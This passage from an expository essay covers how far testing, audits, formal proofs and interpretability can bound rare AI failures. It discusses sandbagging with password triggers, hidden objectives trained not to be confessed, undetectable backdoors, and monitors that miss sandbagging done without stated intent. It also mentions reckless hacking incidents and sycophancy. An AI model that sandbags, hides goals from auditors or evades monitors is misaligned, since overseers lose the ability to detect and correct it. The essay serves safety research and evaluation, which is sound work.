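Searchers who keep finding new failures can use them to estimate how much they have missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows the method from ecology. An ecologist who samples insects in a rainforest will miss many rare species, but can roughly estimate how many from the number of species found only once. In software testing, each input is like an insect, and the behaviour it produces is like the insect's species.

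Suppose that on each independent test, a finding of kind i turns up with probability pᵢ. The chance that this kind stays hidden for n tests and then appears on the next one is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Adding up all the kinds gives the probability that the next test reveals something new:

U = Σᵢ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

The searcher doesn't know the pᵢ, but can count f₁, the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. Its expected value is

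E[f₁] = Σᵢ n pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

Dividing this by n gives the same sum as U, except that the exponent is n − 1 instead of n. For large n the difference is negligible, so

U ≈ f₁/n

This is the Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. The intuition is that any of the n tests, had it come last, would have been a discovery only if no other test had produced the same kind of finding. This is true of f₁ of the n tests.

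If five kinds of failure each appear once in 100,000 tests, the estimated chance that the next test finds a new kind is 5/100,000, or 1 in 20,000. The searcher should expect to run about 20,000 more tests before finding one. Kinds that have already appeared many times don't affect the estimate.

If the search finds no failures, f₁ is zero and so is the estimate, which is too optimistic. Böhme avoids this by also counting ordinary behaviours. He ran AFL, a program that generates test inputs, on software that reads image files, and recorded the path each input took through the code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, nothing had crashed, but 447 paths had appeared only once. The chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 7 in a million. Since a new kind of crash would count as a new discovery, the chance of a crash could be no higher. After another 12 hours, the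 estimate had fallen below 1 in a million.

If the inputs had been independent, the rule of three would have given a much smaller upper limit on the crash rate, about 5 in 100 million after the first 12 hours. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful for deciding whether to continue, because it shows whether the search is still finding new behaviour.

To apply the method to a language model, testers would have to sort its answers into categories. With broad categories, fewer would appear only once, so the search would look more complete than it would with narrow ones. Testers also have to recognise failures. Böhme notes that an automated checker may miss some kinds of security breach even when a test triggers them, and statistical guarantees cover only what the checker can detect.

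### Inputs that depend on earlier findings

The Good-Turing estimate applies only to the searcher's own inputs. Böhme says his statistical claims hold only for inputs that AFL can generate from its starting files. Similarly, a red-teamer's estimate of 1 in 20,000 is not a failure rate for users. Users might encounter these failures far less often because they aren't trying to cause them, or more often if their work involves long sessions that the red-teamer never tried.

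The derivation also assumes that the chance of each finding stays the same throughout the search. Most good searchers deliberately violate this assumption. Someone who finds a new jailbreak will try variations on it, and AFL likewise generates inputs from earlier ones that produced new behavior.

This can bias the estimate in either direction. Suppose the searcher with five one-off failures reruns each one ten times. None of the five is now a one-off, so the estimate falls to zero, although the reruns provided no information about undiscovered failures. If a bounty pays only for the first report of each weakness, nobody has a reason to report a second example, so every weakness looks like a one-off and the estimate is too high.

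A discovery can also make others more likely. Ten minutes into Böhme's test, AFL had run 70.5% of the program's statements, and his method forecast 71.7% after 15 minutes. The actual figure was 83.3%, which he attributes to adaptive search. Two hours later, such a jump would have been impossible because AFL had already reached most of the code. After 12 hours, his method overestimated the total number of paths at about 6,400. After a week, when AFL had found nearly all of them, the estimate was 5,400.

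Böhme found reasonably low bias overall across six programs, and the estimates improved as AFL ran longer. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes to check how far testers can trust such estimates.

A more basic objection is that a programmer can easily write a branch of code that almost no input will reach, and that common or even moderately rare behaviours would give no sign of. Böhme replies that typical programs don't look like this. That may be true of image software, but context-dependent misalignment with a narrow trigger closely resembles such a branch, as with the model that misbehaved only after several sessions with one memory file. For failures of this kind, the number of one-off findings may have no relation to what remains undiscovered.

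### How much should a failed search change our minds?

Let π be the probability, before the search, that the system has a certain kind of failure. Let d be the search's detection power, the probability that it finds such a failure if one exists. If there are no false alarms, the probability that the failure exists despite an unsuccessful search is

π(1 − d) / (π(1 − d) + 1 − π)

If 100 of 1,000 systems have the failure, π is 10%. A search with 70% detection power finds 70 of the 100 and misses 30. Those 30 are among the 930 systems that pass, so a system that passes has a 3.2% chance of having the failure. With 90% detection power, 10 of the 910 systems that pass have the failure, so the chance is 1.1%.

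| Detection power | Remaining probability, starting from 10% | Remaining probability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.2% | 44% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 33% |
| 70% | 3.2% | 23% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

A search's chance of finding a failure depends partly on how often the failure occurs. A random sample of 100,000 inputs has a 95% chance of revealing a failure that occurs on 3 inputs in 100,000, but only about a 10% chance of revealing one that occurs on 1 in a million. If the rarer failure was thought 10% likely to exist before the search, finding no failures lowers that probability only to 9.1%.

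Repeating a search helps if the new search can find what the old one missed. If two independent searches with 70% detection power both find nothing, they lower a 10% prior to 1.0%. If the second search would miss exactly the same failures as the first, the probability stays at 3.2%, its value after the first search.

False alarms also weaken a clean result. Suppose the search has 70% detection power but also raises an alarm on half of the 900 healthy systems. Only 450 healthy systems pass, along with 30 faulty ones, so the probability that a passing system has the failure is 6.3%, compared with 3.2% if there were no false alarms. If the search raises alarms equally often on healthy and faulty systems, passing it is no evidence that a system is healthy. For many failures, testers can rule out false alarms by reproducing the bad behaviour. This is harder when they are testing what a model intends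 or how well it could have done.

### Estimating detection power with planted faults

Nobody knows how many faults an ordinary model has, so auditors can't directly measure what share they find. They can measure it on model organisms, because the researchers who built those models know their faults. Anthropic reported the results of several such audits in its April 2026 assessment.

| Model organism | Auditors | Result |
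|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5, trained to be subtly misaligned | People | They found the problem |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, with ten odd behaviours assigned by system prompts | Automated audit | Found 7 of 10 |
| Four versions of Claude Sonnet 4, trained to be subtly misaligned | Automated audit and a brief review by people | Found 4 of 4 |
| Three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, trained to undermine Anthropic | A person working with an automated agent | Found 3 of 3 |
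| Model that needed several sessions with one memory file | Alignment audit | Missed it |

The combined total of 15 out of 19, or 79%, isn't a useful estimate of detection power, because the auditors used different methods on different models and the faults were not a random sample. Anthropic had extensively optimised only the Haiku model to make its fault hard to discover, and had not explicitly trained the three Sonnet 4.5 models to conceal theirs.

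The individual results are also imprecise. Finding 7 of 10 is compatible with a detection power from 35% to 93%, so a failed search could lower a 10% prior to between about 0.7% and 6.8%. A method that finds all three faults in a test could still have a detection power of only 37%. The four Sonnet 4 models looked worse than the ordinary versions Anthropic compared them with, but the reviewers also found concerning behaviour in all four ordinary versions, because of how Anthropic had trained them. The Sonnet 4.5 exercise is stronger evidence that auditors can tell faulty models from harmless ones, since they correctly passed both harmless models.

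The Haiku exercise comes from a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams in that exercise found the hidden objective. They also ran a much larger experiment, in which an automated agent audited 56 versions of a Llama model. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours and extra training not to admit it. The agent investigated each version and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

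The success rate depended heavily on how the model had acquired its behaviour. It averaged 51% for models that had learned from documents describing the behaviour and had weaker training against confessing, and 22% for models that had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. A failed audit would lower a 10% prior to 5.1% in the first case and 8.0% in the second. An auditor of a real model wouldn't know which figure to use.

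The agent's success also varied by behaviour. Using only ordinary chat, it identified an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to mistaken users in only 17. When the researchers also gave it transcripts from the auditing tool Petri, it found the deference in 41 runs and the concern for animals in 37. It spent less time exploring on its own and often followed up ideas from the transcripts. Adding a tool can therefore make an agent more likely to find some faults and less likely to find others.

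### Auditors against a red team

In Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a red team prepared five models and tried to defeat the auditors. Sandbagging means doing worse on a test than one can, which could make a dangerous model look harmless. Two of the models underperformed unless the input contained a password. The other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

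After 160 person-hours, the auditors had flagged all three harmless models and one of the two sandbaggers. Only the other sandbagger passed, so in this small game passing the audit would have been evidence of sandbagging. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the auditors classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer to a test question brought out the sandbaggers' full abilities, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too.

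Taylor and colleagues say that ten models, including five from an easier trial game, are too few to estimate detection rates. Their result still affects how much weight to give other searches for sandbagging. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, used an automated monitor to read more than 2,700 transcripts from its past tests. The monitor found no model reasoning openly about underperforming on purpose. If it could catch every case of open reasoning, and the transcripts were independent, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate of such cases at about 1 in 900 transcripts. But the institute acknowledges that models could be sandbagging in ways its monitor can't detect. The search may have almost no chance of catching a model that sandbags without writing down its intention, in which case finding nothing hardly changes the probability that models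 are doing this.

### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model, whereas a fault from ordinary training may be more diffuse. Their agent also knew that each model had a planted behaviour. A real auditor must consider that there may be nothing to find, and has no list of behaviours to check ten guesses against.

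Planted triggers can also leave traces. One of the 14 behaviours was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treat everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. When it had a tool that made the model write the user's side of conversations, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The model invented users who worked at Anthropic because its training had included many of them. A trigger that arises by accident might leave no such trace, since the training data may never have contained it.

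Natural faults may also be easier to find. Researchers trained the AuditBench models not to confess, and Taylor's red team built its models with human opponents in mind. Most accidental faults arise without any such effort to hide them, and a model that plans to deceive may reveal this in its written reasoning. Taylor and colleagues think their models may be harder to detect than sandbagging models that arise by accident, but they add that a real sandbagger might adapt to the auditors' methods in ways theirs could not.

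The four Sonnet 4 models in Anthropic's list probably imitate natural faults most closely, because the company made them with realistic variants of its normal training. The audit identified all four. But their faults appeared widely enough for the audit to encounter them, and reliably detecting broad faults doesn't mean an audit will reliably detect narrow ones. Researchers can also plant only the faults they have thought of. Anthropic's tests, for example, had not included the conditions behind the 2026 hacking incidents.

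Developers could check how well their audits find natural faults, which nobody chose for the test, by recording the serious problems that surface after each release and counting how many the audit had already found. The severe recklessness in the hacking incidents would count as a miss, as would GPT-4o's sycophancy. The count would still tend to overstate how well audits detect the rarest faults, because it would leave out any that neither the audit nor later use had revealed.

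## Can a guarantee cover every input?

A worst-case bound guarantees that the failure probability f(x) is at most some limit b for every input in a stated set X. Since the failure rate is an average of f(x), it is also at most b for any mix of inputs from X, and nobody needs to know which inputs are common. If a share u of deployment inputs falls outside X, then

r(Q) ≤ b + u

Unlike the earlier bound, M·r(P) + e, this one does not depend on M, the largest increase in any input's frequency. It holds even if users send the riskiest input in X a million times as often as testers did. However, ruling out failures altogether requires b = 0 and u = 0.

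### When one failure is too many

Paul Christiano, whose RSA-2048 example appeared earlier, argues that a powerful system that could quickly do irreversible damage must never fail too badly, even on new kinds of input or with small probability, so good average performance is not enough. He distinguishes benign failures, in which a system performs poorly on unfamiliar input, from malign failures, in which it keeps acting competently but toward an unintended goal. He considers it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate all benign failures, but he hopes that developers can rule out malign ones.

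Christiano had already framed the problem as *learning with catastrophes* (2016). One commenter on that post doubted that developers need to aim explicitly at avoiding catastrophes, arguing that even a fairly weak system that accepts correction would know enough to avoid them, but agreed that stronger guarantees would be better.

Christiano doubts that testing alone can provide a guarantee that covers every input. If finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, a year of searching finds 24 failures, and a thousand years finds only ten more. Deployment can amount to a much longer search than any developer could run.

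Christiano also proposed an experiment on adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that make a model fail, then training it on them. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) had one language model continue stories. A second model, a classifier with 304 million parameters, rejected any sentence that seemed to describe a character being injured. The classifier failed if it let an injury through. The team trained it on descriptions of injuries that contractors had written to fool it, on automatic paraphrases of these, and on rewrites that contractors made with a tool that suggested word changes.

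| Classifier | Injuries missed in ordinary text | Average time to fool it, without the tool | Average time to fool it, with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 2 of 2,447 | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After all three kinds of attack | 2 of 2,447 | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

Both classifiers missed about 0.08% of injuries in ordinary text, so testing on it could not tell them apart. The rate was low partly because the team had set them to reject about a quarter of harmless sentences too. Yet even after adversarial training, a contractor with the tool could find about 18 failures in an eight-hour day. The failures that contractors found later tended to be subtler. In one, a character's father greets her in the afterlife, which implies that he has died. But when the researchers used the tool themselves, they found more blatant failures than the contractors had. Training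 had made failures harder to find, but it did not show how many were left.

### Proving a property of a network

Formal verification replaces the search with a proof. A verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a property of the output, and tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the set. It can also disprove the property by finding a counterexample.

Most verifiers calculate the range of values that each part of the network could produce. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. The first layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the next layer adds the results. Each result lies between −2 and 2, so a simple verifier concludes that their sum lies between −4 and 4. But the sum is 2x₁, which always lies between −2 and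 2. The simple verifier therefore can't prove that the output never exceeds 3, even though this is true. Better methods track how each value depends on the original inputs.

Networks also contain switches, units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. When a verifier can't tell whether a switch's input will be positive or negative, it can split the problem into two cases. Fifty undecided switches could produce 2⁵⁰ cases, or about a million billion. Good verifiers rule out most cases early, but no known method avoids this exponential growth in the worst case.

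An annual competition tracks what verifiers can do. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe problems that include these:

| Network | Parameters | Numbers in each input | Inputs to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for simple control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | Every state within fixed limits |
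| Sentence classifier for chatbot safety | 4,000 | 30 | A box around one sentence's paraphrases |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Tiny changes to one image |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Changes to chosen pixels, from one to all, in one image |

Only the first row covers every input the network could receive. As the inputs get larger, the sets shrink until they contain only inputs close to single examples. The best verifier solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. But the organisers also report a test on six image classifiers trained to be easier to verify, where the verifier found no answer within 1,000 seconds in 5% of 60,000 attempts.

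A guarantee can also be wrong because the verifier, the program that checks it, can make errors. One early-stage tool gave 955 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and two others gave 94 and 58 such results.

The sentence classifier is the example closest to language model safety. The method used another model to turn sentences and their generated paraphrases into lists of numbers, then drew the smallest box that contained them all. The proof must hold for every point in the box, but a paraphrase that nobody generated could fall outside it. The proof also doesn't cover the model that produces the numbers.

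Covering every possible text is much harder. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token texts, and running a model on all of them at a billion per second would take almost 200 years. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that if a verifier has access only to a model's answers, it must try every text in the worst case. The paper argues that practical verification needs a set of texts with a compact formal description, such as all texts that follow a certain pattern.

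A verifier that reads a model's weights can sometimes avoid testing every text. In *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025) developed an algorithm that can prove a given opening text "overwhelms" a transformer, meaning that nothing a user adds, up to a set length, can change the output. The proof can cover all these additions only because none of them affects the output. They tested the method on a single-layer transformer. For networks beyond roughly ten million parameters, *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that methods for proving the absence of hidden triggers either run out of time or give ranges too wide to be useful. It also warns that a proof about a network's source description may not hold for the program that runs, because a malicious compiler could insert a trigger during compilation.

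### Guarantees around one input at a time

Randomised smoothing works on larger networks because it treats the network as a black box. The operator adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. A small change to the input barely moves the cloud of noisy copies, so it can change the vote only slightly. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change the vote can withstand. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the leading answer has probability p₁ and the runner-up p₂, then the answer stays the same for every change smaller than

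R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.5, a leading answer that wins 84% of the time against 16% gives a radius of about 0.5.

At that radius, their classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, had a certified accuracy of 49%, meaning that for about half of the test images, its answer was correct and no change smaller than 0.5 could alter it. A change of 0.5 spread evenly over an image of 150,528 numbers alters each number by only about a third of one step on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255.

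The 49% is an average over test images, so it depends on the images used. If c is the share of deployment inputs on which the classifier is both correct and certified, the guarantee ensures only that the failure rate is at most 1 − c, and c can change whenever the inputs do. The operator can calculate a new certificate for each input, but it guarantees only that small changes to the input won't change the answer. If an image contains a trigger that makes the classifier fail, its close neighbours probably contain the trigger too, and the certificate may confirm that they all get the same wrong answer.

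Certificates also take a lot of computation, because the operator has to estimate p₁ by sampling. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the rule of three puts p₁ at 99.7% or more, for a radius of 2.75σ. A hundred times as many copies raises the radius only to 4σ. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) says that certificates usually take tens to hundreds of thousands of samples per input, which is impractical for large models. It therefore studies how much of the guarantee remains with fewer samples.

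*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out a further problem with text, which is that ordinary noise has no clear meaning for words because a token such as "poison" cannot be changed by a small amount. The SmoothLLM method instead changes random characters in copies of a prompt and combines the responses. Its guarantee assumes that a jailbreak always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that jailbreaks become less effective gradually, so it assumes only that they fail with at least a certain probability. This is more realistic, but the probability comes from known kinds of attack, so the guarantee depends on future attacks resembling past ones.

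### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Understanding how a network works can make it easier to prove a guarantee that covers every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers, each with about 8,000 parameters, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The 16.8 million possible inputs are few enough to test individually. The team also found that the networks solve the task by giving the most weight to the largest number and copying it. A proof can check these steps separately instead of running the network on every input.

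| Proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check its main parts separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Rely more heavily on the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs are weaker because the explanation is incomplete. For each part the explanation leaves out, the proof has to assume the worst case, and these assumptions add up.

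The results also bound only average accuracy, with all 16.8 million inputs equally likely. A network proven to be 95.3% accurate could still fail on nearly 800,000 inputs, and those might be the only ones a user sends. The proof bounds r(P) with certainty rather than statistically, but applying that bound to a different distribution still requires M.

Writing such proofs by hand for each large model would be impractical. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how, in principle, to derive them from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into simpler features across several layers. In experiments mainly on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the method gave a meaningful limit for single layers of one type, but the errors were too large for it to give one for the whole model.

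### Defining harm precisely enough to prove its absence

Even a perfect verifier needs a formal property to prove. For an image classifier, the property can be that the label stays the same. "No harmful behaviour" is much harder to write as a formula. A rule that a chatbot must never write the word "chlorine" is easy to formalise, but it would block safety warnings and allow instructions that use another name for the gas. A developer could use a learned classifier to define harm, but the proof would then apply to the classifier's judgements, including its mistakes. Even experts often disagree about what is acceptable, as the clinicians who graded ChatGPT's replies showed.

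Christiano suggests using a slow but trusted model as the standard and proving that a faster model never departs badly from it. Someone must still establish that the slow model is trustworthy. Another option is to translate written rules into formulas automatically. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that such translations are usually well formed but often wrong in meaning, so the verifier may prove the wrong rule.

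In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and co-workers proposed a broader programme that combines a model of the world, a formal statement of which outcomes are safe, and a verifier that checks the AI system against both. They want developers to be responsible for providing such guarantees for systems above certain levels of risk or capability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the programme among its priorities, along with ways to turn what a network has learned into ordinary code that engineers can verify.

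*Epistemic Traps* (2026) objects that the world model may be wrong. If it is, a system could pass the verifier and still cause a catastrophe. Suppose a proof limits the chance of catastrophe to one in a billion if the world model is right, but there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important. The overall limit is then about 1%, and a stronger proof would hardly lower it. The world model's omissions have the same effect as untested inputs in the earlier bounds. The proof can still be useful, because its developers have to write down assumptions that others can examine.

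Verification also has limits that faster computers can't remove. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that no sound proof system can verify every instance, because some contain too much information. Proofs about particular systems are still possible, especially when engineers have kept those systems simple.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

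Suppose a bank hires a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company secretly builds in a backdoor and sells customers a service that alters the last digits of the amounts they request so that the classifier approves their loans. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove two theorems about whether the bank could detect the backdoor in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022).

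The first theorem applies to any classifier. It assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Most of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. The company adds a circuit that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature for the rest, and changes the classifier's answer if it is. Only someone with the secret key can produce such signatures. Without the key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. However, someone who reads the weights might notice the circuit.

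The second theorem removes this weakness, but only for certain simple networks with one hidden layer. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Even if the bank inspects all the weights and the training data, it has no efficient way to distinguish the network from one trained without tampering. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve.

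The second result also limits verification. An efficient verifier that certified the honest networks as robust would either wrongly certify the altered ones too or tell the two apart, which the theorem rules out. A sound and efficient verifier therefore cannot certify the honest networks either. A bank could avoid the problem by supplying the random numbers itself and requiring a proof that the company used them correctly.

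Accidental triggers may be easier to find than those in the two constructions above, where someone deliberately hides the trigger with cryptography and keeps a key. Nobody does this in ordinary training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that even a deliberate attacker can't get this protection if the rule for recognising triggers enters training only through the labels on the data. If training can teach a model the rule from labelled examples, a defender with equally good examples can run the same training and learn it too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked reliably and resisted this kind of reconstruction.

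Kaneko's defender, though, already has examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, which someone searching for a rare failure lacks. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) points out another difference: if a model has learned to deceive its developers, the behaviour must arise from the network's design and its training data, rather than from a trigger that an attacker chose at random. Developers can study the whole training process for clues, but they may not be able to rely on defences that use learning, since a similar learning process produced the deception. Natural triggers may therefore be easier or harder to find than planted ones, and the theorems don't show which.

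### Restricting what a model can receive or do

A developer who can't prove anything useful about all inputs can allow fewer of them. Suppose an assistant accepts only a form with five menus of ten options each, which allows 100,000 possible inputs. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, running them all amounts to a proof, but users can no longer ask for anything that isn't on a menu.

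If a guarantee covers only some inputs, something must keep the others out. A menu does this reliably, but a classifier that checks whether a free-text question is on topic will make mistakes. If 1% of a billion daily inputs are off topic and the classifier lets through one in 1,000 of those, the model will receive 10,000 inputs a day that the guarantee doesn't cover.

The other option is to restrict actions. *Containment Verification* (2026) describes proofs about the software that stands between an agent and the outside world. The agent can request only certain types of action, and the software checks each request against fixed rules. For example, a payment agent's software might reject any transfer over $100 or to an unapproved account. If the proof covers every request the agent could make, the guarantee holds for any input, whether or not the model is aligned. That includes triggers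 nobody could find or test, such as the factors of RSA-2048.

Such a guarantee holds only if every effect the agent has on the outside world passes through the verified software, so *Containment Verification* also recommends isolating the agent and limiting what it can reach. In the 2026 hacking exercises, a proof would not have helped if the Claude models' accidental internet connection had bypassed the software. The paper also describes a case in which the verifier accepted a proof even though nothing was monitoring the system's safety in operation. Its guarantee applies to a mathematical description of the software, not directly to the running program.

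The rules can cover only what the software can detect. A limit on transfers is easy to check, but software that handles only the type and size of an action can't determine whether a reply encourages a user's delusion. An agent can also do harm through a series of permitted actions. With only a $100 limit per transfer, it could send $100,000 in 1,000 payments, so the rules also need to cover daily totals. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that monitoring agents as they run is the only surveyed approach that companies have put into production, but the guarantees from monitoring cover only one step or a few. In one study, agents that use tools to carry out transactions did not reliably complete the task safely even when most of the individually unsafe actions were blocked.

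Proofs about this kind of software are becoming easier to produce. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that the leading models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in their ability to write formal proofs. A developer doesn't have to trust the AI that writes a proof, because a separate program checks it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) predicts that coding agents will make such proofs practical for much of the infrastructure around AI systems. These proofs would strengthen the barriers around a model whose behaviour nobody can verify, but people would still have to decide which actions to allow.

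## Can evidence from inside the model make up for missing inputs?

Even without a proof, a developer can look inside a model for signs of a failure that no test has produced. The weights are the same whether a user asks for a recipe or pastes in the factors of RSA-2048. With the sampling settings fixed, they determine f(x), the probability of failure on input x, for every input, including those nobody has sent yet. It might seem that someone who understood the weights well enough wouldn't need to know what users will type.

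Evidence from inside the model can only partly make up for missing inputs. Anyone who understood the weights could find a trigger before it came up. But the failure rate r(Q) also depends on how often the trigger will occur in use, which nobody can learn from the weights. Most internal methods also examine activations, which exist only once the model has processed a particular input.

| Method | What it needs from inputs |
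|---|---|
| Comparing the weights with an earlier version's | Nothing for the comparison, but usually example texts to interpret the differences |
| Calculating a failure rate from the weights | A formula for the input distribution |
| Extrapolating from activations | A sample from the distribution of interest |
| Probe, a simple classifier that reads activations | Labelled examples, ordinary inputs to set a threshold, and each new input |
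| Anomaly detector | Ordinary inputs to define "normal", and each new input |
| Steering, which alters activations during a test | Test inputs, and usually contrasting examples to find the right alteration |

### What the weights show without any input

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of neurons, units that each compute a single number. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that a neuron multiplies this number by a fixed vector and adds the result to a running total that passes from layer to layer. The vector is part of the weights, so the neuron can only push the total forward or backward along one line, whatever the input. Without running the model, an auditor could therefore list the neurons that push toward a dangerous word. But whether a neuron fires and how later layers use its output both depend on the input.

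Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning. They used model organisms, some with backdoors, to develop auditing methods that find the trained behaviour from the weights. The auditor doesn't need to know a backdoor's trigger, because the training has already changed the weights.

The comparison needs an earlier version that lacks the fault. If a disposition from pretraining survived post-training, both versions may contain it, and the comparison could miss it. Ordinary post-training also changes many neurons for legitimate reasons. To interpret the changes, the researchers relied partly on the passages that made each neuron fire most strongly, so the analysis still depended on sampled text.

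The same approach can reveal abilities that ordinary tests miss. Shone and Dunlap examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and most of the forgetting methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. If so, a low score on a knowledge test shows only that the test's questions didn't bring the knowledge out, and some other input might.

### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

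Wu and Hilton studied a simplified version of the rare-failure problem by asking how often a model would rank a chosen token as the most likely next token. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions defined by explicit rules, such as strings of hexadecimal characters. These rules let them draw over 4 billion inputs from each distribution to find the true probabilities. The target tokens had probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. A random sample of 65,000 inputs has only about a 1 in 15,000 chance of including one where the model ranks the rarest target token first.

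They compared two ways to get an estimate with much less computation. Their version of importance sampling uses the model's internal calculations to search for inputs that produce the target token. Activation extrapolation works without finding such inputs. It records the activations just before the model's output and splits each one into a part that favours the target token and a remainder. It then combines the first part from one input with the remainder from another. Ten thousand inputs give 100 million combinations, and the estimate is the share of combinations that would produce the target.

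Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling. However, Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates using the known true probabilities before scoring the methods. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that a developer who needed the estimate wouldn't have those probabilities. They scored the methods on the same models and distributions without the adjustment. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no input that produced the token and returned an estimate of zero, while extrapolation tended to overestimate.

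Extrapolation errs because it treats the two parts as independent. If one part is extreme only on inputs where the other is ordinary, recombining them creates activations that are extreme in both parts, which no input would cause. Parulekar and Liu instead fit a distribution to the activations and move toward the rare event in steps, as Eshra and colleagues did with prompts. This method was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, the older extrapolation method did better because it tended to overestimate. A developer worried about catastrophe might reasonably prefer the older method.

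A method that doesn't have to find the triggering input could cover some of the cases that testing misses. Wu and Hilton use the hash function SHA-256 as an example. In practice, nobody can find a text with a particular hash by searching, but someone who knows that a model computes the hash can treat the result as random and estimate the probability of a match as 1 in 2²⁵⁶. This estimate holds only for inputs chosen without regard to their hash, because someone who already had a matching text could send it repeatedly.

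Without that kind of understanding, current extrapolation methods rely on the assumption that rare activations resemble more extreme versions of common ones. If a password switches on a separate part of the network, and no sampled input contains the password, the sampled activations may provide no information about what happens when the password appears. Parulekar and Liu also warn that some of the extreme activations their method reaches may not correspond to any text.

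### Can a wide enough distribution cover everything?

Both kinds of estimate apply to a stated input distribution, P. Wu and Hilton discuss choosing a P wide enough to cover the inputs that will occur in deployment. In the earlier bound, r(Q) ≤ M · r(P) + e, such a choice reduces e, the untested share of deployment inputs, to zero. But M, the largest ratio of an input's frequency in deployment to its frequency under P, can then become enormous.

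Suppose P picks each token at random from a vocabulary of 48,262, the size used in these experiments, so that every text of a given length can occur. Suppose also that each token of real text is about as hard to predict as a choice among 20. A typical 32-token text is then about 10¹⁰⁸ times as likely to occur among real texts as under P, a factor of about 2,400 per token. To show that the model fails on at most one in a million real texts, an estimator would have to put r(P) below 10⁻¹¹⁴. Even for an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹, the 4 billion samples behind the "true" values would contain only about four examples.

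A narrower distribution reduces M but may leave out the trigger, so Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence rather than certified bounds for arbitrary deployment prompts. They have tested the method only on the same small models.

### Calculating a rate without running the model

The Alignment Research Center, the research non-profit where Hilton works, has since moved to studying simpler networks. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton describes the center's "matching sampling principle", the conjecture that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, a method that exploits the network's structure can estimate it at least as well.

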